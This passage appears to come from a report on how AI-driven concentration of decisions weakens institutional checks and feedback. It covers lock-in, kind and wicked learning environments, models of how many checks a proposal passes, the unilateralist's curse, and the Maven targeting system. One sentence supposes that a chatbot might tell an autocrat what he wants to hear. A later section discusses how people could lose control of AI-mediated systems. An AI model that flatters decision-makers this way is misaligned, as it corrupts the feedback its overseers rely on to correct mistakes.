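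But votes only help if the voters' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that today's language models share many of their mistakes, and a vote won't correct a change that affects most of the voters in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of the argument than about storing information or preventing rebellion. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

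It is also unclear how much each source of instability matters. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

Most of this concerns whether lock-in is possible, but people disagree more about whether it is likely. One argument that it is likely is that there is a lot of time for it to happen. If the chance of entering a permanent state is one in a thousand each year, the cumulative chance reaches 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but people who see the danger may find ways to reduce it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if the chance became permanently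 tiny, one feature of society would already be stable. That is true, but reliably preventing permanent dictatorship is very different from living under one.

People's motives are also uncertain. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted to control the distant future, and a regime could pursue this in stages, first securing itself for a few decades and then using that time to extend its rule. But Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. They also expect that getting powerful groups to agree would be a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

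Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. But in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in*, published later, argues in much more detail that lock-in is feasible, but mostly leaves open how likely it is.

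Protecting democracy or basic rights in the long run may require some stability. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have institutions that resist all changes except those from a few accepted sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Somebody would have to decide which sources to accept and who gets a vote, and those decisions might be very hard to change later.

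## Why do institutions sometimes fail to learn that a decision was wrong?

If the director of the benefits agency keeps her caseworkers on the payroll, a failed switch to software costs £10 million instead of £120 million. But she will only bring them back if she learns in time that the software has failed.

### Five steps from a result to a correction

Corrective feedback has five steps and can fail at any of them. The result of a decision occurs, someone observes it, someone traces it to the decision, someone with the power to change the decision learns of it, and that person acts on it.

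The results of a decision may come too late for the people who made it to learn from them. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Many of the managers who chose asbestos had therefore retired before their workers fell ill.

Sometimes the institution never observes the result of its decision. A family that loses its housing benefit and moves into a relative's spare room drops out of the agency's records, just as a family that no longer needs help does.

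People can also see a result and attribute it to the wrong cause. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was known for recognising typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and predicted that they would develop the disease. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients.

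Bad news may never reach anyone who can use it. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in the cold. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about their objections.

Finally, the person in charge may know that a decision was wrong and do nothing. For example, the Australian government kept issuing unlawful welfare debts under its Robodebt scheme for years after government lawyers had questioned the scheme's legality.

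Suppose each of the five steps works 80% of the time when the earlier ones have worked. The agency then corrects about a third of its mistakes (0.8⁵). If it dismisses the caseworkers who used to notice harm, the chance of observing a result might fall to 30%. Even if the other four steps work as well as before, the agency then corrects only about 12% of its mistakes (0.8⁴ × 0.3).

### Kind and wicked learning environments

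In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. In a kind environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback that links outcomes to the judgements behind them. In a wicked one, the feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as it was for the typhoid doctor.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later decide about. They call an environment kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, collecting more of the same data may not help. For example, a personnel manager who trusts an entrance test never sees how the applicants she rejected would have performed. If the people she hires get excellent mentors, they do well whether or not the test is any good. And if the local university has lowered its standards without her knowing,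 this year's applicants differ from the ones she learned from. People tend to assume that the cases match, partly because it is unclear how to correct for information they don't have.

One bad experience can also stop an institution from learning. If the director relaxes a rule in a month when spending happens to rise for other reasons, she may never relax it again, and so never find out that relaxing it was harmless.

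*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when we can trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable connections between what the expert can notice and what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn these connections through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

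Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, even when they can't at first explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet the first condition, and one large study found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

People can feel confident in their judgments even when those judgments are poor. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he felt just as convinced about the next candidate.

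At the benefits agency, a caseworker who suspects a forged payslip can phone the employer and find out within a day whether she was right. The director changes the rules once or twice a year, and by the time the effects are visible, rents and wages have changed too. Kahneman and Klein describe feedback on such long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". So when AI helps the director take over decisions from caseworkers, the person making them may learn from mistakes more slowly than the caseworkers did.

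This is a reason to distrust the director's intuition, but software might still do better than both her and the caseworkers. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgements with statistical ones. The statistical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the humans in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Statistical methods have the advantage when the available clues are weak, because they find more of them and use them consistently.

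But such a method needs a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. If the agency doesn't record what happens to families after it cuts their benefit, its software can't learn from those outcomes either.

### The cases nobody checks

Even careful records can mislead an agency if its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 households are overpaid. A model flags 5,000 households for investigation, and investigators find overpayments in 2,000 of them.

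| | Flagged and investigated | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Paid correctly | 3,000 | 92,000 |

The model has missed 60% of the overpayments, but the agency sees only the first column. Investigators find an overpayment in 40% of the cases they check, eight times as often as if they picked households at random, so the model looks excellent to the agency.

If the model had missed only 500 overpayments, it would have caught 80% of the total, but the first column would look the same. The agency can't tell these two situations apart, however many flagged households it investigates.

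It could if it also checked 1,000 unflagged households at random. It would expect to find about 32 overpayments in the first situation and about five in the second. But this would put well over 900 families who have done nothing wrong through an investigation.

The problem can get worse when the agency updates the model. If most of the missed households have undeclared savings, while most of the flagged ones have irregular wages, the new training data will contain many examples of irregular wages and few of undeclared savings. With the next model, the agency will again send investigators to people with irregular wages.

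*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) found a similar problem at the US tax agency. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't record race. In simulations, choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax did not produce this gap, but choosing them to minimise the number that find nothing tended to raise the rate for Black taxpayers. These simulations were possible because the agency also audits a random sample of tax returns. A high success rate, which made the benefits agency's model look excellent, can therefore be the wrong target.

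Decisions also change the people they are about. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* points out that athletes whom selectors leave out often lose the coaching and competition they would need to prove the selectors wrong. Similarly, if a welfare agency refuses someone a training course because a model predicts long unemployment, the person may stay unemployed for lack of the course. The agency will then count the prediction as correct.

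### Why power weakens learning

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch wrote that power is, in a sense, "the ability to afford not to learn". He thought of governments as systems that steer by feedback. Powerful actors can make their surroundings adapt to them instead of adapting themselves, as weaker actors must. For example, when an agency's director misunderstands claimants, the claimants lose money, just as they do when they misunderstand the agency's rules.

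Powerful people may also hear less of the truth, because their subordinates have reasons to hide bad news. Suppose 30% of an agency's programmes are failing. If officials feel safe, they report 90% of the failures and give every other programme a good report. There is then a 4% chance that a programme with a good report is failing (0.03/0.73). If officials fear for their careers and report only 20% of the failures, the chance is 26% (0.24/0.94). The good reports look the same to the director in both cases, but she sees fewer bad reports in the second, which she may take as a sign that the agency is doing better.

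During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later revised the figure to 200 million. In the meantime, the state took grain from villages based on the inflated reports, contributing to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported growth with changes in the light that satellites record at night, which statistics offices cannot edit. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that grew by 4% would report 5.4%. The gap did not appear in the parts of GDP that rely on information from third parties. This is good evidence that the published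 figures are wrong, but not that rulers believe them, since a government may know the true figures and publish false ones.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper, proposes one way that rulers end up deceived. Repression protects a dictator today but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes a bad decision more likely. In the model, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and even a rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble".

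Unlike a dictator, the benefits director can hear from journalists, courts and opposition politicians what her staff won't tell her. But once the operations official is her only subordinate, he may be the only person inside the agency who knows that the software he set up is failing.

### Can AI tell a ruler the truth?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argue that a ruler who turns to data because he distrusts his officials could make his own false beliefs worse. Like Deutsch, they treat political systems as feedback systems. In democracies, voters, journalists and opposition parties show governments where they went wrong, although imperfectly. Autocrats suppress much of this criticism to protect themselves, and then need another way to learn of their mistakes.

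Machine learning seems to offer autocrats a way to find out what citizens think without elections or open debate, but the ruler's ideology shapes which data officials collect, what they train the systems to achieve and how they interpret the results. If police arrest mainly members of one ethnic group, a system trained on arrest records will identify members of that group as likely dissidents. Police then arrest more of them, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Democracies have such loops too, but people there can protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the software may reproduce the officials' prejudice, with nobody outside the government able to correct it.

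Farrell and colleagues give an example from China's campaign against rural poverty, which President Xi Jinping had claimed as a success for big data and AI. Some officials moved poor people from their villages into city flats, which improved the statistics, but the people later fell back into poverty. Xi came to question uniform numerical targets. The leadership also loses one of its few honest sources of information about local failures if software censors complaints as soon as they appear online.

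The essay relies on cases and does not measure how often AI misleads rulers. Eddie Yang's working paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* provides more direct evidence. Yang trained censorship software on Chinese data and found that it was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, since people who fear punishment write less of what they think. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people suddenly spoke openly. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. Censorship is only one task, though, and a government can suppress dissent even with inaccurate software if it doesn't mind punishing the wrong people.

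Some information is also hard for frightened subordinates to falsify. Presidents can see the same satellite images that exposed exaggerated growth figures, and AI makes it cheaper to count crops or construction sites from space. An autocrat who wants to know the size of the harvest probably has a better chance today than Mao did in 1958. It is much harder for him to find out what people think of him. He may still not ask, or his advisers or a chatbot may tell him what he wants to hear.

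### Could accurate advice erode shared knowledge?

Even if nobody hides anything and the AI's advice is good, an institution could become worse at recognising mistakes if its people stop learning. The earlier argument that AI could shrink the knowledge people share rests on a mathematical model in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). They released this working paper in February without peer review, and they do not test the model's predictions against data.

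In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For a caseworker, general knowledge might include how rents, wages and benefit rules affect each other in her town. She adds a little to it whenever she looks into a family's situation, but she ignores this when deciding how much effort to make, because the added knowledge helps almost entirely other people.

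General knowledge also gets out of date. Let X be its precision (one divided by the variance of the community's error), C the new information that everyone's effort adds in one period, and S the amount by which the world changes. The precision in the next period is then

1/(S + 1/(X + C))

If S is 0.25 and people add 2 to the precision every period, a precision of 2 stays at 2, because 1/(0.25 + 1/4) = 2. If they stop adding to it, it falls to 1.33, then 1, then 0.8, and continues towards zero.

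When AI gives every caseworker accurate advice about each family, caseworkers have less reason to investigate for themselves. They investigate less, and general knowledge declines too. In the model, nobody can use facts about a case without the general knowledge to interpret them, so investigating becomes even less worthwhile and caseworkers do even less of it.

How much general knowledge is lost depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge shrinks but settles at a lower level. If the same fall reduces effort by more than 4%, a community that starts with general knowledge below a tipping point eventually loses all of it, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. If the AI is accurate enough, this happens from any starting point.

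In both cases, moderately accurate AI can make people better off in the long run, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. Sharing more widely what people learn always helps. The MIT Stone Center describes a remedy that follows from the model, which is to halt AI systems that give such personal advice until shared knowledge has recovered, and then permanently limit their accuracy.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a reply to the model, objects that the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds, which nobody has measured. A response of more than 4% is very large. Economists usually find that a 1% change in wages changes working hours by less than 1%, although people may give up mental effort more easily than paid work. The reply also argues that the remedy is politically infeasible, and points out that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies.

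Another of its objections is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension, where shared knowledge still shrinks but doesn't disappear. The objection is probably stronger for protein design, where AI has already helped scientists make discoveries, than for one town's housing problems, which somebody has to notice before they appear in any data.

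There is some evidence for the first part of the mechanism. People ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, apparently because they now ask AI. They therefore add less to a public store of knowledge, but this does not show that their software has become worse. An agency could similarly lose knowledge without making worse decisions at first. The loss would matter when the agency's software started to make a new kind of mistake and nobody on the staff knew enough about housing to recognise it.

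### How AI can improve feedback

AI can also help an institution notice mistakes that people would miss. Brazil's federal government used to choose municipalities for corruption audits by public lottery. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni trained a model on the municipalities' budgets and the audit results. In their simulations, audits that followed the model's predictions found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

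This comparison was reliable because the lottery had also sent auditors to places nobody suspected. If a government replaced all its random audits with targeted ones, it would catch more corruption at first but gradually lose the ability to see the corruption its model missed, so it would do better to keep choosing a small share of audits by lottery.

AI can also read far more complaints than a head office can. In 2025, the UK government tested Consult, a tool that groups responses to public consultations by theme, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials who had read the replies. This is encouraging for the benefits agency, where complaints used to reach the director only if a caseworker and a regional manager both passed them on.

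An AI summary of the most common complaints may leave out the most important ones. If 30 of 10,000 complaints are from families facing eviction, a summary of the five most common problems will probably omit them. An operations official who controls the tool can tell it to report rare but serious harm separately, but he can also tell it to leave out complaints about software he set up.

These tools mostly improve the middle steps, from observing a result to getting the news to the director. Suppose the first four steps each work 80% of the time, but the director acts on only one warning in ten. The agency then corrects about 4% of its mistakes (0.8⁴ × 0.1). If AI made observation perfect, this would rise to only 5%. If she acted on 80% of the warnings instead, it would rise to 33% without any AI.

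When an institution dismisses a warning, an outside body that also received it can still investigate. In 2007, researchers at Imperial College London, who used statistical software to look for unexpected deaths in hospital records, sent a series of alerts about the trust that ran Stafford Hospital in England. The trust's managers blamed the figures on the way staff recorded diagnoses. The national regulator also knew about the alerts. It opened an investigation in 2008 and found serious failings in emergency care.

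## How do fewer checks, irreversibility and weak feedback combine?

Losing checks is most dangerous in an institution that makes irreversible decisions or is slow to discover its mistakes. The argument for this has five steps:

1. AI lets fewer people decide what a high-impact institution does and carry it out.
2. When fewer people take part, a proposal faces fewer independent checks.
3. A bad proposal that faces fewer independent checks is more likely to take effect, unless AI improves the proposals or the remaining checks enough to make up for the loss.
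4. A bad decision does more harm if it is irreversible, and also if the institution is slow to notice and repair it.
5. Losing checks therefore adds the most expected harm where decisions are irreversible and feedback is weak.

Evidence for the first step is still mixed. The rest of the argument is about what happens where AI does concentrate decisions.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the steps fit together. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from a real agency. Let p be the chance that a proposal is bad, n the number of independent checks, and c the chance that any one check stops a bad proposal. All the checks miss it with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. A bad proposal that takes effect does irreversible harm I at once, and then harm h in every period until somebody detects and repairs it. If the chance of this is d per period, it takes 1/d periods on average.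 The expected harm from each proposal is

p(1 − c)ⁿ(I + h/d)

Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, each check stops half of the bad ones, and h is 1.

| | Four checks | One check | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, quickly repaired (I = 0, d = 0.5) | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 0.0875 |
| Irreversible, slowly repaired (I = 100, d = 0.05) | 0.75 | 6 | 5.25 |

Cutting the checks from four to one multiplies the expected harm by 8 in both rows, but the added harm is 60 times larger in the second row.

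Most of this difference comes from irreversibility. When I is 100, the total harm from a bad decision is 102 with quick repair and 120 with slow repair, so feedback makes relatively little difference. When I is 0, slow repair raises the harm from 2 to 20. Feedback therefore matters most for harm that builds up, such as a wrong deduction from every monthly payment, which is effectively irreversible if nobody ever notices it.

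The model covers only one decision at a time, so it understates the value of feedback. An agency can't undo an eviction it caused, but if it learns why the eviction happened, it can avoid causing others in the same way.

It also assumes that d stays the same when the checks disappear. But the caseworkers who could refuse to apply a rule also noticed what it did to families. In the earlier example, dismissing them cut the share of mistakes the agency corrects from about 33% to 12%. If d falls in the same proportion, harm in the reversible case rises from 0.0125 to 0.27, a factor of 21 instead of 8. In the irreversible case, it rises from 0.75 to 7.7, a factor of about ten.

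AI could also raise d, for instance by finding patterns in complaints. If it doubled d, the harm with one check would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 in the reversible case, but only from 6 to 5.5 in the irreversible one.

### How many checks were there?

The number of reviewers can be much larger than the number of independent checks. Four independent reviewers who each miss half of the bad proposals together miss about 6% (0.5⁴). Now suppose that in half the cases all four ask the same AI model and adopt its answer, which is also wrong half the time. In those cases they are really one reviewer, so together they miss

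0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 28%

of bad proposals. A hundred such reviewers would still miss 25%.

Dismissing reviewers would add less expected harm at an agency in this position. Cutting their number from four to one would multiply the expected harm by 1.8 instead of 8, because the agency already lost most of its protection when the reviewers began to rely on the same model.

Adding people can make an institution less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. One error might make all the guards fail at once, each guard might make less effort because others were on duty, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with increasing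 numbers of guards, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses, including the one about shared errors. The simulation shows that these two effects can occur, but not how common they are in real institutions.

Reviewers can make less effort for the same reason guards do. If four reviewers each rely on the other three and so catch only 16% of bad proposals, together they do no better than one careful reviewer who catches half. Removing reviewers therefore removes checks only if they judged proposals for themselves and were willing to say no.

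### How much better would AI have to make decisions?

AI could offset the loss of three checks in the model by cutting p by a factor of 8, from 10% to 1.25%. It could instead help the remaining reviewer stop 94% of bad proposals, which is as good as four checks that each stop half. It could also do some of both. If AI halves the number of bad proposals and the remaining reviewer stops 90% of the rest, expected harm is lower than with the original four checks.

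The required improvement depends heavily on how good the old checks were.

| Share of bad proposals each old check stopped | Factor by which AI must cut p |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 125 |

People who welcome these tools and people who fear them probably disagree mainly about how often officials and lawyers already stop bad proposals. Someone who thinks that most officials sign whatever reaches their desk would need AI to prevent only about a quarter of bad proposals to welcome it, while someone who has watched good lawyers stop bad rules would need it to prevent nearly all of them.

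There is little evidence on how far AI cuts p for real policies. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, accurate chatbot suggestions roughly halved caseworkers' wrong answers, but designing a new benefit rule is a different kind of problem from answering a test question with a known answer.

AI is also much less likely to prevent deliberate abuses than honest mistakes. If the director wants to hold back payments from opposition regions, a more capable tool will help her do it more effectively unless it refuses. The old checks could stop both mistakes and abuses, so any improvement from AI has to come from preventing mistakes alone.

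### What checks cost

Every check also stops some good proposals. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors, both rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with what they call a polyarchy, where any one unit can accept it.

Suppose each check blocks a good proposal 10% of the time. Four checks then let through 66% of good proposals (0.9⁴), and one check lets through 90%. If nine proposals in ten are good and each good one is worth 1, the average value of a proposal, after subtracting expected harm, is:

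| Number of checks | Reversible, quickly repaired | Irreversible, slowly repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −5.19 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −2.27 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

One check is best when decisions are reversible, and an agency that requires four will lose more from delayed and abandoned improvements than it saves. When decisions are irreversible, eight checks are best, and an agency with only four would do better to reject every proposal. So the model doesn't support keeping every check on every decision.

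An organisation can also reject fewer good proposals by not requiring everybody to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a larger committee should require more approvals to accept a project, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. With the same error rates as before, suppose that seven people review each proposal and six must approve it. A bad proposal gets through about 6% of the time, just as it does with four reviewers who must all agree, but a good one gets through 85% of the time instead of 66%.

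The drawback is that seven people have to read the proposal. Sah and Stiglitz make this extra work central to their analysis, and say that without it organisations could easily reach perfect decisions. If AI reduces the work of reviewing, their model suggests using more reviewers, as long as their errors remain independent. A director who instead dismisses reviewers because there is less work to do is doing the opposite of what the model suggests.

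### Power to act and power to veto

So far, each person added to a decision could stop it. Adding people who can each act alone instead makes a bad decision more likely. Suppose four people each independently miss half of all bad proposals. A bad proposal goes ahead 6% of the time if all four must approve it, but 94% of the time if any one of them can launch it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people all want the common good, and each can take the same step alone. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everybody, and harmful steps happen too often, a result known as the unilateralist's curse.

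In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, imported some for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose a step has a true value of −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone wrongly takes the step 16% of the time. With four people who can each act, the chance that at least one does so is already about half. The same assumptions give the following results for five people under different rules, for a harmful step and for an equally beneficial one:

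| Rule | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial step (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse. When everybody has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides, and good initiatives fail. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution, though some of those vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

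The curse gives concentrated power one advantage, because letting a single person decide cuts the chance of the harmful step from 58% to 16%. But that person's errors and biases remain, and a majority vote does better with both kinds of step, provided the voters judge independently. If all five adopt one model's answer, their vote is no better than one person's decision.

AI could reduce the number of people with a veto inside each institution and increase the number of institutions that can act alone. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and doing so would be a mistake. In each country, the plan must pass four independent checks, each of which stops it 90% of the time. The chance that at least one country goes ahead is then about 0.2%. If AI lets each government act with only one such check, the chance rises to 88%.

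Good intentions don't prevent this, and fear of disaster can make it worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI in which the developer most worried about disaster may have the most reason to hurry. If it believes its rival is less careful, it will want to build AGI first, even though its own safety work may be inadequate. The paper presents this as a case of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism differs because the most frightened developer moves first, not the most optimistic one.

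Acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues from such cases that a general rule of conformity would do more harm than good, because loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone. Some commenters replied that new technology makes mistakes more global and harder to reverse, so history is a poor guide. Their reply is strongest for releasing an organism or a weapon design, and much weaker for ordinary policy.

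The kind of action a person takes alone also matters. A caseworker can leak an unlawful order without anybody's consent, and the 87% chance that at least one of 414 staff would leak it comes from the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. But such a leak usually lets courts and voters consider a decision that the director wanted to make without them, whereas Austin left nobody else anything to decide once he had released his rabbits. A rule against acting alone should therefore treat exposing a decision differently from carrying one out.

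### Does concentration lead to catastrophe?

The harm model gives only averages, which can hide how large a possible loss is. With one check and an irreversible decision, an expected harm of 6 is a 5% chance of a harm of 120. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5. Most people would refuse the second bet, but a director betting other people's homes may not feel the difference between the two.

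Concentration can increase the chance of a very bad result even if it doesn't make the average decision worse. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) compares a society that divides authority among many people to an investor who divides her money among many managers. If the managers are equally good on average and act independently, her expected return is the same with one manager as with ten, but her actual return varies much more with one.

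Suppose one policy in ten would ruin the benefits service in any region that used it. If the director sets a single policy for all ten regions, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail. If ten regional managers each choose a policy independently, one region in ten still fails on average, but the chance that five or more fail is only about 0.16%. This difference matters most when recovery becomes very hard past a certain number of failures. The agency might rebuild four failed regions with staff from the other six, but if all ten failed, it would have no other regions to draw staff from. Sah similarly argues that one bad dictator can damage a country so badly that it performs poorly for many years.

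Sah's historical evidence is loose. He notes that most developing countries after the Second World War had highly centralised governments and that most did poorly, though a few, such as Singapore, did strikingly well. This pattern fits his theory, but it also fits many others. He also considers the objection that a society with few rulers can choose them more carefully. He thinks careful selection helps, but candidates learn to pass the tests, and nobody can fully foresee which abilities rulers will need.

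None of this shows that concentrated power will lead to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for the whole path. People permanently lose control through delegation only if authority moves to AI-mediated systems, people's real influence shrinks, and every realistic way of restoring it disappears. Delegation alone doesn't establish the last two conditions, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't estimate probabilities.

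This objection works against anyone who infers catastrophe from concentration. But the five-step argument is only that losing checks raises expected harm, most of all where mistakes are permanent or hidden. That can be true even if the worst result is a few thousand wrongful evictions. An agency that became eight times as likely to cause them would have a serious problem, even if a new government could restore every check within a year.

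Earlier decisions also partly determine whether anyone can restore the checks. In the model, removing one check that stops half of all bad proposals doubles the expected harm from every later proposal. If one of those proposals abolishes another such check, the expected harm doubles again.

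## Who decides on the use of force when AI prepares the decision?

Nobody can reverse the deaths a military strike causes, so the checks before the strike matter most. Software now does much of the work of the people who used to provide those checks.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon became the main contractor.

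### From sensor to strike

Analysts used to gather information from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Maven puts the information on one map and lets the user proceed from there to a strike. It relies partly on public demonstrations and Palantir's documents, so real operations may differ in detail.

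| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals | Which databases to connect, and when to correct them |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in images | Whether the label is right |
| Nomination | Ranks possible targets | Which targets go on the list, and whether attacking them is lawful |
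| Weapon pairing | Suggests aircraft or missiles, comparing time, distance and fuel | Which one to use |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Whether to strike |
| Assessment | Shows and stores images of the damage | Whether the strike worked |

People decide at every step, but mostly about what the software shows them. A commander can more easily reject a target at the top of the list than notice one that should have ranked higher. Whoever designs the ranking therefore has some control over which targets commanders consider.

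Analysts need to check Maven's labels carefully. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. If that means 40% of its labels are wrong, analysts checking 1,000 labels have to reject 400. Soldiers in early exercises switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had dropped.

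Military Times also reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, as part of Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives such a draft reads the argument for the strike before forming her own view, like the caseworkers who saw a chatbot's answer next to the question.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven is that the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which describes how the corps developed the software in a series of exercises.

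Army leaders hoped to go further and let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people share the work equally and each decision needs only one person, each has 72 seconds per decision. That falls to 36 seconds if two people have to look at every target.

The comparison with Iraq rests on exercises and interviews. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. In an exercise, targets aren't hidden among civilians, and nobody dies if a unit picks the wrong one. The study gives no measure of performance and no source for the two staff numbers.

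The two numbers may also count different things. The larger one covers everyone the Iraq cell benefited from, while the 20 people in the exercise relied on software from at least 21 companies, some of whose engineers worked beside the soldiers. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but its report quotes the figures from the CSET study and so adds no independent evidence. The figures make a large reduction in staff plausible but don't establish a hundredfold one.

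The war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. But planners had begun choosing targets before the war, so the figure doesn't mean they selected 1,000 in a day.

The number of strikes also differs from the number of targets the software can process. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a unit would consider 24,000 possible targets a day, 24 times as many as the United States hit. An intelligence official quoted by CSIS claims language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Even if that is true, preparing targets 50 times faster doesn't produce 50 times as many strikes, because a military also needs aircraft, missiles and targets worth attacking. Neither the number of strikes nor the number of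 targets processed measures how many targets were correct.

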